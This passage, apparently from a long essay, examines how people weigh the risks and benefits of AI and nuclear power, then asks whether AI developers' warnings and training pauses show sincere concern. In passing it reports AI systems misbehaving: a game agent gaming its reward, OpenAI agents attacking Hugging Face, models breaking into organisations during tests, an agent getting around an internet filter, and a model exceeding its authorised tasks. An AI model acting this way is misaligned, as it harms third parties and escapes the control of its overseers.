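Part of this inverse relation reflects real differences between the items. When Skagerlund and colleagues repeated the study with 41 students, ecstasy scored 6.3 for risk and 1.7 for benefit, while reading scored 1.4 and 6.1. A list with plenty of illegal drugs and healthy habits will produce a strong inverse relation even among people who judge every item carefully. But driving a car and having children scored above the list's average for both risk and benefit.

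Skagerlund and colleagues also calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings for each person who had given both. The average was about −0.5 in both studies, and among the students the correlations ranged from −0.86 to −0.04 (practically no relation). Students who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tended to have a weaker inverse relation. (In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, not ten.) This fits the idea that people can override their first feeling, but 41 students are too few to settle it.

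### Comparing technologies and comparing people

All these correlations compare activities with each other. To find out whether support and fear can coexist, we have to compare people's views of a single technology.

Suppose everyone thinks vaccines are more useful and safer than nuclear power. Across the two technologies, perceived risk and benefit then have a perfect inverse relation. But the people who think nuclear power most useful may also think it most dangerous, perhaps because they better understand how powerful it is. The averages can't rule this out. Skagerlund's −0.86 is an extreme example, because one group rated risk and a separate group rated benefit.

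Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016), in *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, compared people with one another. They surveyed British adults about illegally downloading music or e-books, where the risk was getting caught and punished. People who saw more benefit tended to see slightly less risk, with a correlation of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. They cite an average correlation of −0.12 from Finucane's work, with a range from 0.07 to −0.44 (probably also across people, though they don't say so). They call their own result fairly strong, but at −0.20, perceived benefit accounts for only 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

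Even with a much stronger correlation, many people would see both more benefit and more risk than most people do. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of people above the median on both is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, where *r* is the correlation.

| Correlation across people | Share above the median on both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| −0.12 | 23% |
| −0.20 | 22% |
| −0.44 | 18% |
| −0.85 | 9% |

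If perceived risk and perceived benefit were unrelated, a quarter of people would be above the median on both. Finucane's average correlation of −0.12 would lower that share by only about two percentage points, and even a correlation of −0.85 would leave nearly one in ten people above both medians.

People above the median don't always have a high opinion of something, though. In the music survey, the average score for benefits was about 23 on a scale from 7 to 49, below the midpoint of 28. Many people in the upper half therefore saw only modest benefits. The formula shows that when the correlation is weak, some people can see both large benefits and large risks, but we need their actual answers to count them.

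The correlation is also stronger for some technologies and some people. Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including pesticides, vaccination and gene technology. Among those who said they enjoyed thinking hard, the correlation between benefit and harm to humans was about −0.5 for both uses of gene technology. At that correlation, about 17% of the group would rate both benefit and harm above the median. This group's judgements may have been more consistent because they had thought more about the subject, or because they had already taken sides.

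So the affect heuristic is compatible with people feeling both hope and fear about a technology, but it is a good reason to doubt how well they weigh the two. Someone can rate both the benefits and the risks as high and still feel less afraid after hearing good news about the benefits. An engineer who has just seen her reactor beat its output target has learned nothing about what happens if the cooling fails. If she now feels safer, her estimate of the risk is worse than it was, even though she still takes the risk seriously.

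### Enthusiastic and worried about AI

For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found that 77.3% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 69.6% felt worried about the potential risks. Everyone answered both questions, and the two shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% felt both.

But this includes people who agreed only "somewhat". Ambivalence in the strict sense means holding strong positive and strong negative views at the same time. 35.3% strongly agreed that they were enthusiastic and 30.8% strongly agreed that they were worried. These shares add up to less than 100%, so the share who strongly agreed with both could be anywhere from 0 to 30.8%. Enock and Margetts put the anonymised answers online, so readers can calculate the actual figure.

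Here too, enthusiasm seems to go with less worry. People who used chatbots at least once a week had almost seven times the odds of feeling enthusiastic and about a third of the odds of feeling worried, after allowing for age, sex, education and politics. Using chatbots may reassure people, or worried people may avoid them.

The sample probably included more enthusiasts than a typical group would. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite. Enock and Margetts also cite a 2025 survey in which 63% of the British public thought chatbots beneficial and 47% were concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, the share who held both views could be as low as 10%.

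A single question about whether AI is good or bad can't detect ambivalence. In *Conditional Values*, a preprint from October, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries to a question of this kind. They sorted people into eleven groups by their values, excluding their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, so opinion was divided within every group. The best predictor of a favourable view was optimism about science and technology in general. That fits the idea that people judge AI by a broader feeling, though many may instead have concluded that science usually helps.

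Psychologists measure ambivalence by asking about positive and negative views separately. Schepman and Rodway did this for AI in a 2020 scale, which Flanders and Nungsari cite as evidence that positive and negative attitudes can coexist. In 1995, Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed combining two such scores by taking their average and subtracting the gap between them. On scales from 1 to 7, a person who is torn and scores 6 on both gets 6, while a person who doesn't care and scores 1 on both gets 1. An enthusiast who scores 6 for positive and 1 for negative gets 3.5 − 5 = −1.5.

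### Hopes and fears in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries early that year for *Beyond Killer Robots*, measuring the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately. The benefits were economic growth, better government planning, helping political parties talk to voters, and helping humanity face threats to its existence. The risks were mass unemployment, losing control over our lives, manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence from AI. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint.

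| Country | AI benefits | AI risks | AI will help with existential threats | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | 4.73 | 5.40 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | 4.44 | 5.59 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 | 4.24 | 5.60 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
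| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | 4.12 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | 4.13 | 5.54 |

Every average is above the midpoint. The Chinese public was the only one that rated the benefits higher than the risks.

Averages like these could still hide two opposed camps. Jungherr and colleagues don't report the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but a routine check in their analysis sets a rough limit on it. They tested how well the other answers predicted each score. For perceived risk, those answers, which included perceived benefit, accounted for only about 15% of the variation (a variance inflation factor of 1.18), so the correlation can't be much stronger than 0.39 in either direction. By the earlier formula, even a correlation of −0.39 would leave about 19% of people above the median on both scores, so these countries don't seem to consist of two separate camps.

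Many people had no clear opinion. Jungherr and colleagues let people say they couldn't assess a statement, and only 677 of the thousand British respondents rated all four benefits. In surveys without this option, such people may choose the middle of the scale or agree with the statement, and either answer could look like mixed feelings.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it, after allowing for perceived benefits and several other attitudes. They had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people may think their country needs the technology because it is dangerous and other countries are developing it. This is the same race argument that Szilard made about the atomic bomb. They also suggest that some people may see AI as important and so rate both its promise and its danger highly. Their survey can't distinguish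 these explanations.

In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults interviewed at home, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) also found that people who were generally willing to trust automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. They call this combination of openness and watchfulness "vigilant trust". Researchers often assume that people who trust a technology see less risk in it, but in this survey only the belief that automated systems mean well went with lower perceived risk.

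### Agreeing with everything

Another possible explanation for all these results is that some people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Someone who agrees out of politeness, first that AI will bring benefits and then that it will bring risks, gives the same answers as someone who is torn.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist's study shows how misleading this could be. They expected the inverse relation between risk and benefit to be strongest among people who dislike thinking hard. Instead, those people's ratings of benefit and of harm to humans rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.4. On a scale from 1 to 11, the group rated vaccination 7.4 for benefit and 6.8 for harm, and pesticides 7.0 for benefit and 7.4 for harm. Its averages for every technology, on every question about harm or benefit, fell between 6.4 and 7.5, while the averages of people who enjoyed thinking ranged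 from 3.5 to 8.7.

Many people in the first group probably gave much the same answer each time, rather than having deeply mixed feelings about everything from food additives to stem cells. The way Sleboda and Lagerkvist chose the group makes this even more likely. They used thirty statements about thinking, and agreeing with eighteen of them counted as disliking it. Someone who ticked "agree" for all thirty would score 84 points, below the cut-off of about 88, and so would be classed as a person who disliked thinking.

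The nine-country survey gives a similar reason for caution. In Taiwan, people agreed on average that their country should do everything in its power to prevent attacks, including using military force (5.31 out of 7), but also that military force is never justified (5.48). People who score one of these statements high should score the other low. Americans came closer to this pattern, averaging 5.01 on the first statement and 3.70 on the second. Taiwan's high scores for both the benefits and the risks of AI should therefore be treated with more caution than the American ones, though a translation problem could also have caused the contradiction.

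A tendency to agree with any statement can't easily explain all of Ding and colleagues' findings. People who agree with everything should also agree that machines mean well, yet that belief went with lower perceived risk. Enock and Margetts' results are more vulnerable, because people with this tendency would agree with both "I feel enthusiastic" and "I feel worried." At least 47% of their respondents gave both answers, but fewer may have meant both. They could have included a statement such as "I see little to worry about in AI chatbots" and checked whether the worried people rejected it. Another solution is to ask people to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, as the researchers in the 2023 survey did, because people can't do that just by agreeing.

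### Everyday worries and catastrophic ones

People who say they worry about AI may not be thinking of a catastrophe. Enock and Margetts asked about "potential risks" without naming any, so people who fear bad medical advice from a chatbot count as worried along with those who fear human extinction.

Jungherr and colleagues did ask about threats to humanity's existence. In every country except Italy, people agreed more strongly with that statement than with the one about unemployment. But the English statement was easy to accept, because it was only that "unchecked" AI development "could" pose existential threats. Someone could agree while putting the chance at one in a million and expecting governments to keep AI in check. By the definition used here, that person is concerned only if they think the danger should change what someone does.

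The German version was the stronger claim that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat. Germans gave it an average rating of 5.03, which is lower than the British or American average, as we'd expect for a stronger claim, but still clearly on the side of agreement.

The table also shows that people on average agreed both that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats and that it could become one. Both the hope and the fear are about existential threats, so this is closer to supporting a technology while fearing its catastrophic risks than enthusiasm about chatbots mixed with worry about wrong answers would be. However, in most of the European countries the hopeful average was barely above the midpoint. To count the people who held both views strongly, we would need to compare each person's two answers.

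### Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power

For *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* (2008), Karen Bickerstaff, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues combined a national survey with focus groups on radioactive waste and climate change. When nuclear power came up as a way to limit climate change, many participants reconsidered their opposition to it, though they didn't become enthusiastic. The researchers called this new attitude towards a feared technology "reluctant acceptance".

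In a related British survey, Pidgeon, Irene Lorenzoni and Wouter Poortinga found that more people would accept nuclear power if they believed it helped limit climate change. But this acceptance depended heavily on the alternatives offered, and very few people preferred nuclear power to renewable energy.

The affect heuristic alone doesn't explain reluctant acceptance very well. If people judged reactors by a single feeling, learning about a new benefit should also have made reactors seem safer. Reluctant acceptance suggests that people can change their minds about what to do without feeling much better about the technology. They had compared it with something else they feared, as Weinberg did when he weighed the dangers of reactors against those of coal, and in the decision models this means that the value of the alternative fell.

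Reluctant acceptance is also weaker support than enthusiasm. Someone who accepts reactors only because of climate change would presumably stop supporting them if wind and solar power could do the job. An opponent of nuclear power could argue that the researchers, or the politicians who used the same argument, obtained this acceptance by presenting a narrow choice. That criticism is fair only if people had better options that nobody mentioned, because most decisions about energy do involve choosing between dangers.

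Enock and Margetts asked people about the benefits and risks of chatbots, but not what they would give up to avoid the risks. A respondent who said she was both enthusiastic and worried might want AI to carry on as it is, or might gladly give up some of the benefits for a slower and safer version.

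## AI developers who warn about AI: what they say and what they do

In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that some of the technology's "most aggressive pursuers" signed. (Sergiu Klainerman is a mathematician who doubts that superintelligence is close.)

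Under the decision models, the three men could believe the statement and keep building AI without contradicting themselves. But their signatures are weak evidence that they believed it, because the statement contained no probability, deadline or promise. There is now much more to judge them by, because several developers have since explained their fears at length, and in 2026 their companies paused some training, held back models and asked for new laws.

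### How the warnings grew

Jack Clark explained his fear in the October 2025 speech in which he also called himself an optimist. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about software the company had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat kept circling through a barrel worth extra points, hitting walls and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark thinks the makers of chatbots face the same problem, because they also reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. By 2025 he was also worried that AI systems had begun to write useful parts of the code for their successors.

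Clark's proposals were mild for someone who was "deeply afraid". He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and he wanted people in the industry to listen more. He didn't ask anyone to slow down, although he expected a crisis that would let governments do something more drastic.

Amodei has written separately about his hopes and his fears. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI might cure diseases and end poverty. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, discusses the dangers of AI that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023, but that he disliked "doomerism", which he considered exaggerated and almost religious. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June,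 compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi writes that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories begin by hoping that AI could create "a dramatically better future", then warn that this isn't guaranteed.

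*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signers wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI if it ever became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Someone could sign that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. The letter is still useful evidence, because the big surveys of AI researchers reached few people at these companies. From it, we know that more than a thousand of their employees both work on AI and think its dangers should change what governments do. We can't tell what share of employees agree, because we don't know how many read the letter and decided not to sign.

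In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

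An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

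Amodei opposed slowing down when others proposed it in 2023. He still thinks that proposal made little sense because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for such dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers could use the extra time well now that the models show the behaviour that worries them. Bostrom's most detailed timing models rest on the same idea. The idea is also convenient for Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was ahead by September 2026.

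On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a sequel, and a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They wanted limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before going past each limit. Altman admitted this was an unnatural position for him. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

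### Two people who left

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. AI companies still use a version of that argument to explain why they keep building AI.

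Jacob Coxon was much harsher about his employers. After working at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of risking human extinction by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Klainerman reports that his posts had more than 170 million views within days and that researchers still at Anthropic backed him. According to NDTV, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested. Anthropic first sold shares to the public ten weeks after he resigned.

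Hinton gave up less than Coxon did, since he was 75 and already famous. But neither now has a salary from an AI company that could motivate what he says. Both warned of the same danger as the people who stayed, so it is hard to argue that only someone with a product to sell would give such warnings. Their departures are much weaker evidence of whether the people who stayed are sincere. The Anthropic researchers who publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs seem to agree with him about the risk. They may have stayed because they think they can do more about it from inside, or because they do not want to lose their own shares.

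### The case that they don't mean it

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to Clark's speech by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit the industry. Even a safety rule that looks like a burden can do this. If new rules cost every AI developer $50 million a year, a startup with $100 million would spend half its money on them in the first year. Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of the $81.3 billion it raised when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026.

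Marc Andreessen had made a broader version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using an economist's story about Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was wicked. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws, which removed competition from legal shops. Andreessen counted AI company chiefs as bootleggers if they stood to profit from rules that kept out new competitors. His argument allows for sincere warnings about AI, since the bootleggers need the Baptists to be sincere. But he added that a cynic would call some apparent Baptists bootleggers too, because they earn a living by attacking AI. A company chief could also be both, sincerely fearing AI while profiting from the rules.

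Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that strict rules for the most advanced developers would let the leading companies write the rules and then "close the club behind them". He also pointed out that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

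Other critics think the warnings are advertising for the product. Quartz called Amodei's January essay a positioning statement as well as an assessment of threats. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, makes the most detailed case for this view by comparing the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and fundraising.

| Warning in 2026 | Business event close to it |
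|---|---|
| 4 June: Clark co-writes an essay on AI that builds AI | 3 days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares |
| 12 September: Amodei calls for slower progress | 10 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 November: Amodei announces a delay and asks for a speed limit | 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading |

The programmer admits that he can't prove anyone planned this. The dates are very weak evidence, because Anthropic had so much going on that autumn. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its share prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Any warning between 22 September and 19 November would have fallen within about two and a half weeks of one of these events. Anthropic's shares did rise by about 7% on the morning of 30 November, but a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

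The oldest complaint is that anyone who believed the warnings would stop developing AI. Landymore (2026) made it as a joke in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*: "If only there was someone who could do something about ..." David Karpf, the critic of technological optimism, made it more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei, though very concerned, was not concerned enough to delay selling shares.

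Together, these complaints make a strong case. A company warns that its own technology could be catastrophic, asks for rules that it can afford better than its rivals, keeps building and becomes enormously rich. A clever company with no fear would do the same things. To show that the developers' fear is real, we need to find something they have done that such a company would not have done.

### What the developers say in reply

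The early warnings weaken the charge that developers warn about AI to advertise it. Clark and Amodei wrote about the burning boat in 2016, and Amodei also worked on a paper about AI's risks that year. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with nothing to sell. Like Weinberg's 1944 note about power reactors, this shows that the belief came before the motive critics use to explain it. It can't rule out that Amodei later found the belief useful, or that money changed his view of what he should do about it.

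Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, would not crush startups because it put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That is a good answer about the smallest companies, but a weaker one about a company just big enough to challenge Anthropic.

Amodei's reply to "then stop" depends on the idea that the size of the risk isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he complains that people imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, whether they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they will hold a model back if something looks wrong. So a careful company can reduce the total risk by taking part. This is consistent with the decision models, where protective work made building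 now more attractive. But the probability that matters in those models is the risk that remains after people have made their choices, including careless ones. Even if good choices could make the risk very small, we would still need to know how likely people are to make them.

Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He says its purpose is not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and he claims that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a real mechanism, but his only evidence is his own observation. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that new employees also have an obvious reason to praise whatever their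 new boss cares about.

Amodei admits that this plan has a serious difficulty, because the leading company has the most influence over others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi, who is more worried about AI than Amodei, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and pulling others along in both. He thinks this is a bad bargain if Anthropic's best safety practices are still far from good enough.

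Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is important, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. thezvi sees no reason to expect Amodei to notice in time. A person whose fortune depends on continuing will find it easy to believe, sincerely, that each new danger is one more problem to solve.

Some observers accept that the developers have mixed motives. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, believes that Amodei is earnest and also that Anthropic benefits when people see AI as too dangerous for small companies. That seems more plausible than pure sincerity or pure self-interest. The harder problem is finding out what the company does when the two conflict.

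### What the pauses prove

An act is evidence of real concern only if a company without that concern would have been less likely to do it. A small sacrifice that nobody demanded can therefore be stronger evidence than a large one made after a scandal. Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be sincere or to fear only lawsuits. If a sincere company would delay a certain model 80% of the time and one that feared only lawsuits would delay it 60% of the time, seeing the delay should raise our estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to only 57%. If those probabilities were 50% and 10%, our estimate should rise to 83%.

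For years, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was the best-known sacrifice the company had promised, but it never paused. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could defend the change with the race argument, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than quietly breaking it. But the company already knew about competition when it made the pledge, and the pledge was valuable because it would apply when it was hard to keep. It was also the closest thing Anthropic had to a published statement of what would make it stop.

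But both companies did stop some work later that year. These are the main cases, with the motives other than fear of a catastrophe that could explain each one.

| What the company did in 2026 | What it cost | Other motives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Blame and lawsuits if criminals used it for hacking |
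| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Two weeks, and a longer wait for its largest planned run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic paused some cybersecurity tests and riskier training in August | Several weeks of that work | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September | A "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | One of its agents had got around an internet filter |
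| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The sales and publicity of a major launch | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and good publicity |

Legal and reputational motives explain the August and September pauses about as well as concern about AI's risks does. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers, and any business would interrupt its work after that, just as an airline that cared only about profit would ground its planes after a crash. But the pauses show that the companies can stop when they want to, which weakens the claim that competition leaves them no choice but to continue.

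Commercial motives could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests. Few customers want an assistant that does things they haven't allowed. Still, a company that cared only about short-term sales might have released it with a warning, so the decision is some evidence of caution, though weak evidence of a fear of extinction.

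In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need one. According to ETV Bharat, he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. He apparently thought each company could hold back a model when it found a problem, without a general agreement to slow down. Since Zuckerberg delayed a model while seeing no need for an industry-wide slowdown, a delay doesn't prove that a developer has the greater fear that Amodei and Altman describe.

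The Mythos case is stronger because Anthropic held the model back for four months while it was ahead of its rivals. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Tech Trenches calls his post defensive and notes that it came months after the decision. Mythos was very good at hacking, so a company worried about being sued might have waited too, but it probably would have tried harder to find a way to sell the model sooner.

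### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay that Amodei announced in November is the most interesting case, because he says that no accident caused it. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January, mainly to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. (Weights are the numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) Amodei said he would extend the delay if the work wasn't finished by January.

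*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the CEO's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up almost half of it. Meanwhile, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Taking good engineers off the next product is more expensive than publishing an essay.

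There are several reasons to discount the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits that they will make up some of the lost time. Better protection for the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because they are its most valuable property. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches complains, or will see when training begins. Tech Trenches does accept that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would be illegal.

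The prospectus is also relevant to the advertising charge. In it, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its investors and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. That would be an odd place to announce a delay meant mainly to impress investors. In November, Amodei described the same delay as an example for others to follow. The two descriptions are compatible, although Tech Trenches treats them as one fact told in two ways for two audiences. A delay can be good for safety and bad for revenue, and it has to be both to be a sacrifice.

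Amodei also introduced a waiting period. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the period could grow over time. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. A sincere person could easily hold both positions, since a company that waits falls behind less if its competitors have to wait too. The difference gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will give up on its own.

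Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and Amodei hasn't said that anyone will verify the 14 days. He did let in outside evaluators, the first step of his September plan. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the increase to the company's use of AI. So an outside group supports the main factual claim behind Amodei's warning. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi says evaluators at both companies have less than the promised "employee-like" access because the companies are protecting their secrets. Karpf adds that outside supervision works in banking because the government can punish the banks.

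### What they ask governments to do

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would apply to companies at or near the front, including his own. Officials or licensed testers would examine new models, and the government could block the dangerous ones. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and people to be able to sue AI companies that fail to take reasonable care, even if those companies have obeyed the law. A company that only wanted to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either of these.

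But six weeks earlier, Politico had reported on a 37-page bill that Anthropic was promoting privately in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a halt to a model, and the department would have had to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and outside evaluation. Critics said these included parts of SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported a year before.

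Two days after the report, an Anthropic official said the company would change the wording about state laws. Amodei may have changed his mind between October and November, or his lobbyists may have asked for what they thought Congress would accept. But what people tell officials in private is usually better evidence of what they want than what they publish, which is why Bohr's letters to Churchill and Roosevelt count in his favour. In this case, the private document was weaker than the public one. The private document is the best evidence for the regulatory-capture charge and is much more specific than anything Sacks offered in 2025.

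OpenAI's proposal is vaguer. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. OpenAI said it would publish its own scores over time, a small concession to its rivals because the scores are commercially sensitive. The company set no figure at which anyone would have to stop and proposed no one to enforce a limit. Its strongest statement, quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, is that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this commitment applies only once someone decides that control is at risk.

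A developer also gives up little by asking for regulation that the government is likely to refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September plan on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The plan did, however, irritate two governments whose favour would be useful to Amodei.

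Anyone who justifies building AI on the grounds that rivals will build it anyway should want an agreement to hold back. Amodei supports agreements to slow down, which counts in his favor, but he calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, only the first of which is about rivals: authoritarian countries might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, and assumes that the answer is no. If that assumption is right, competition is not Amodei's main reason for building AI, and his case depends on his belief that people can make it safe.

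## How the labels and the nuclear comparison fit the AI debate

Amodei keeps building AI partly because he believes that people can make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that building powerful AI will end in disaster. According to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 profile in The New York Times, he told the reporter at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing the reporter. The word "doomer" fits him, but a press feature reposted on Slashdot is wrong to also call him a "techno-pessimist".

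### Technology enthusiasts who want to stop superintelligence

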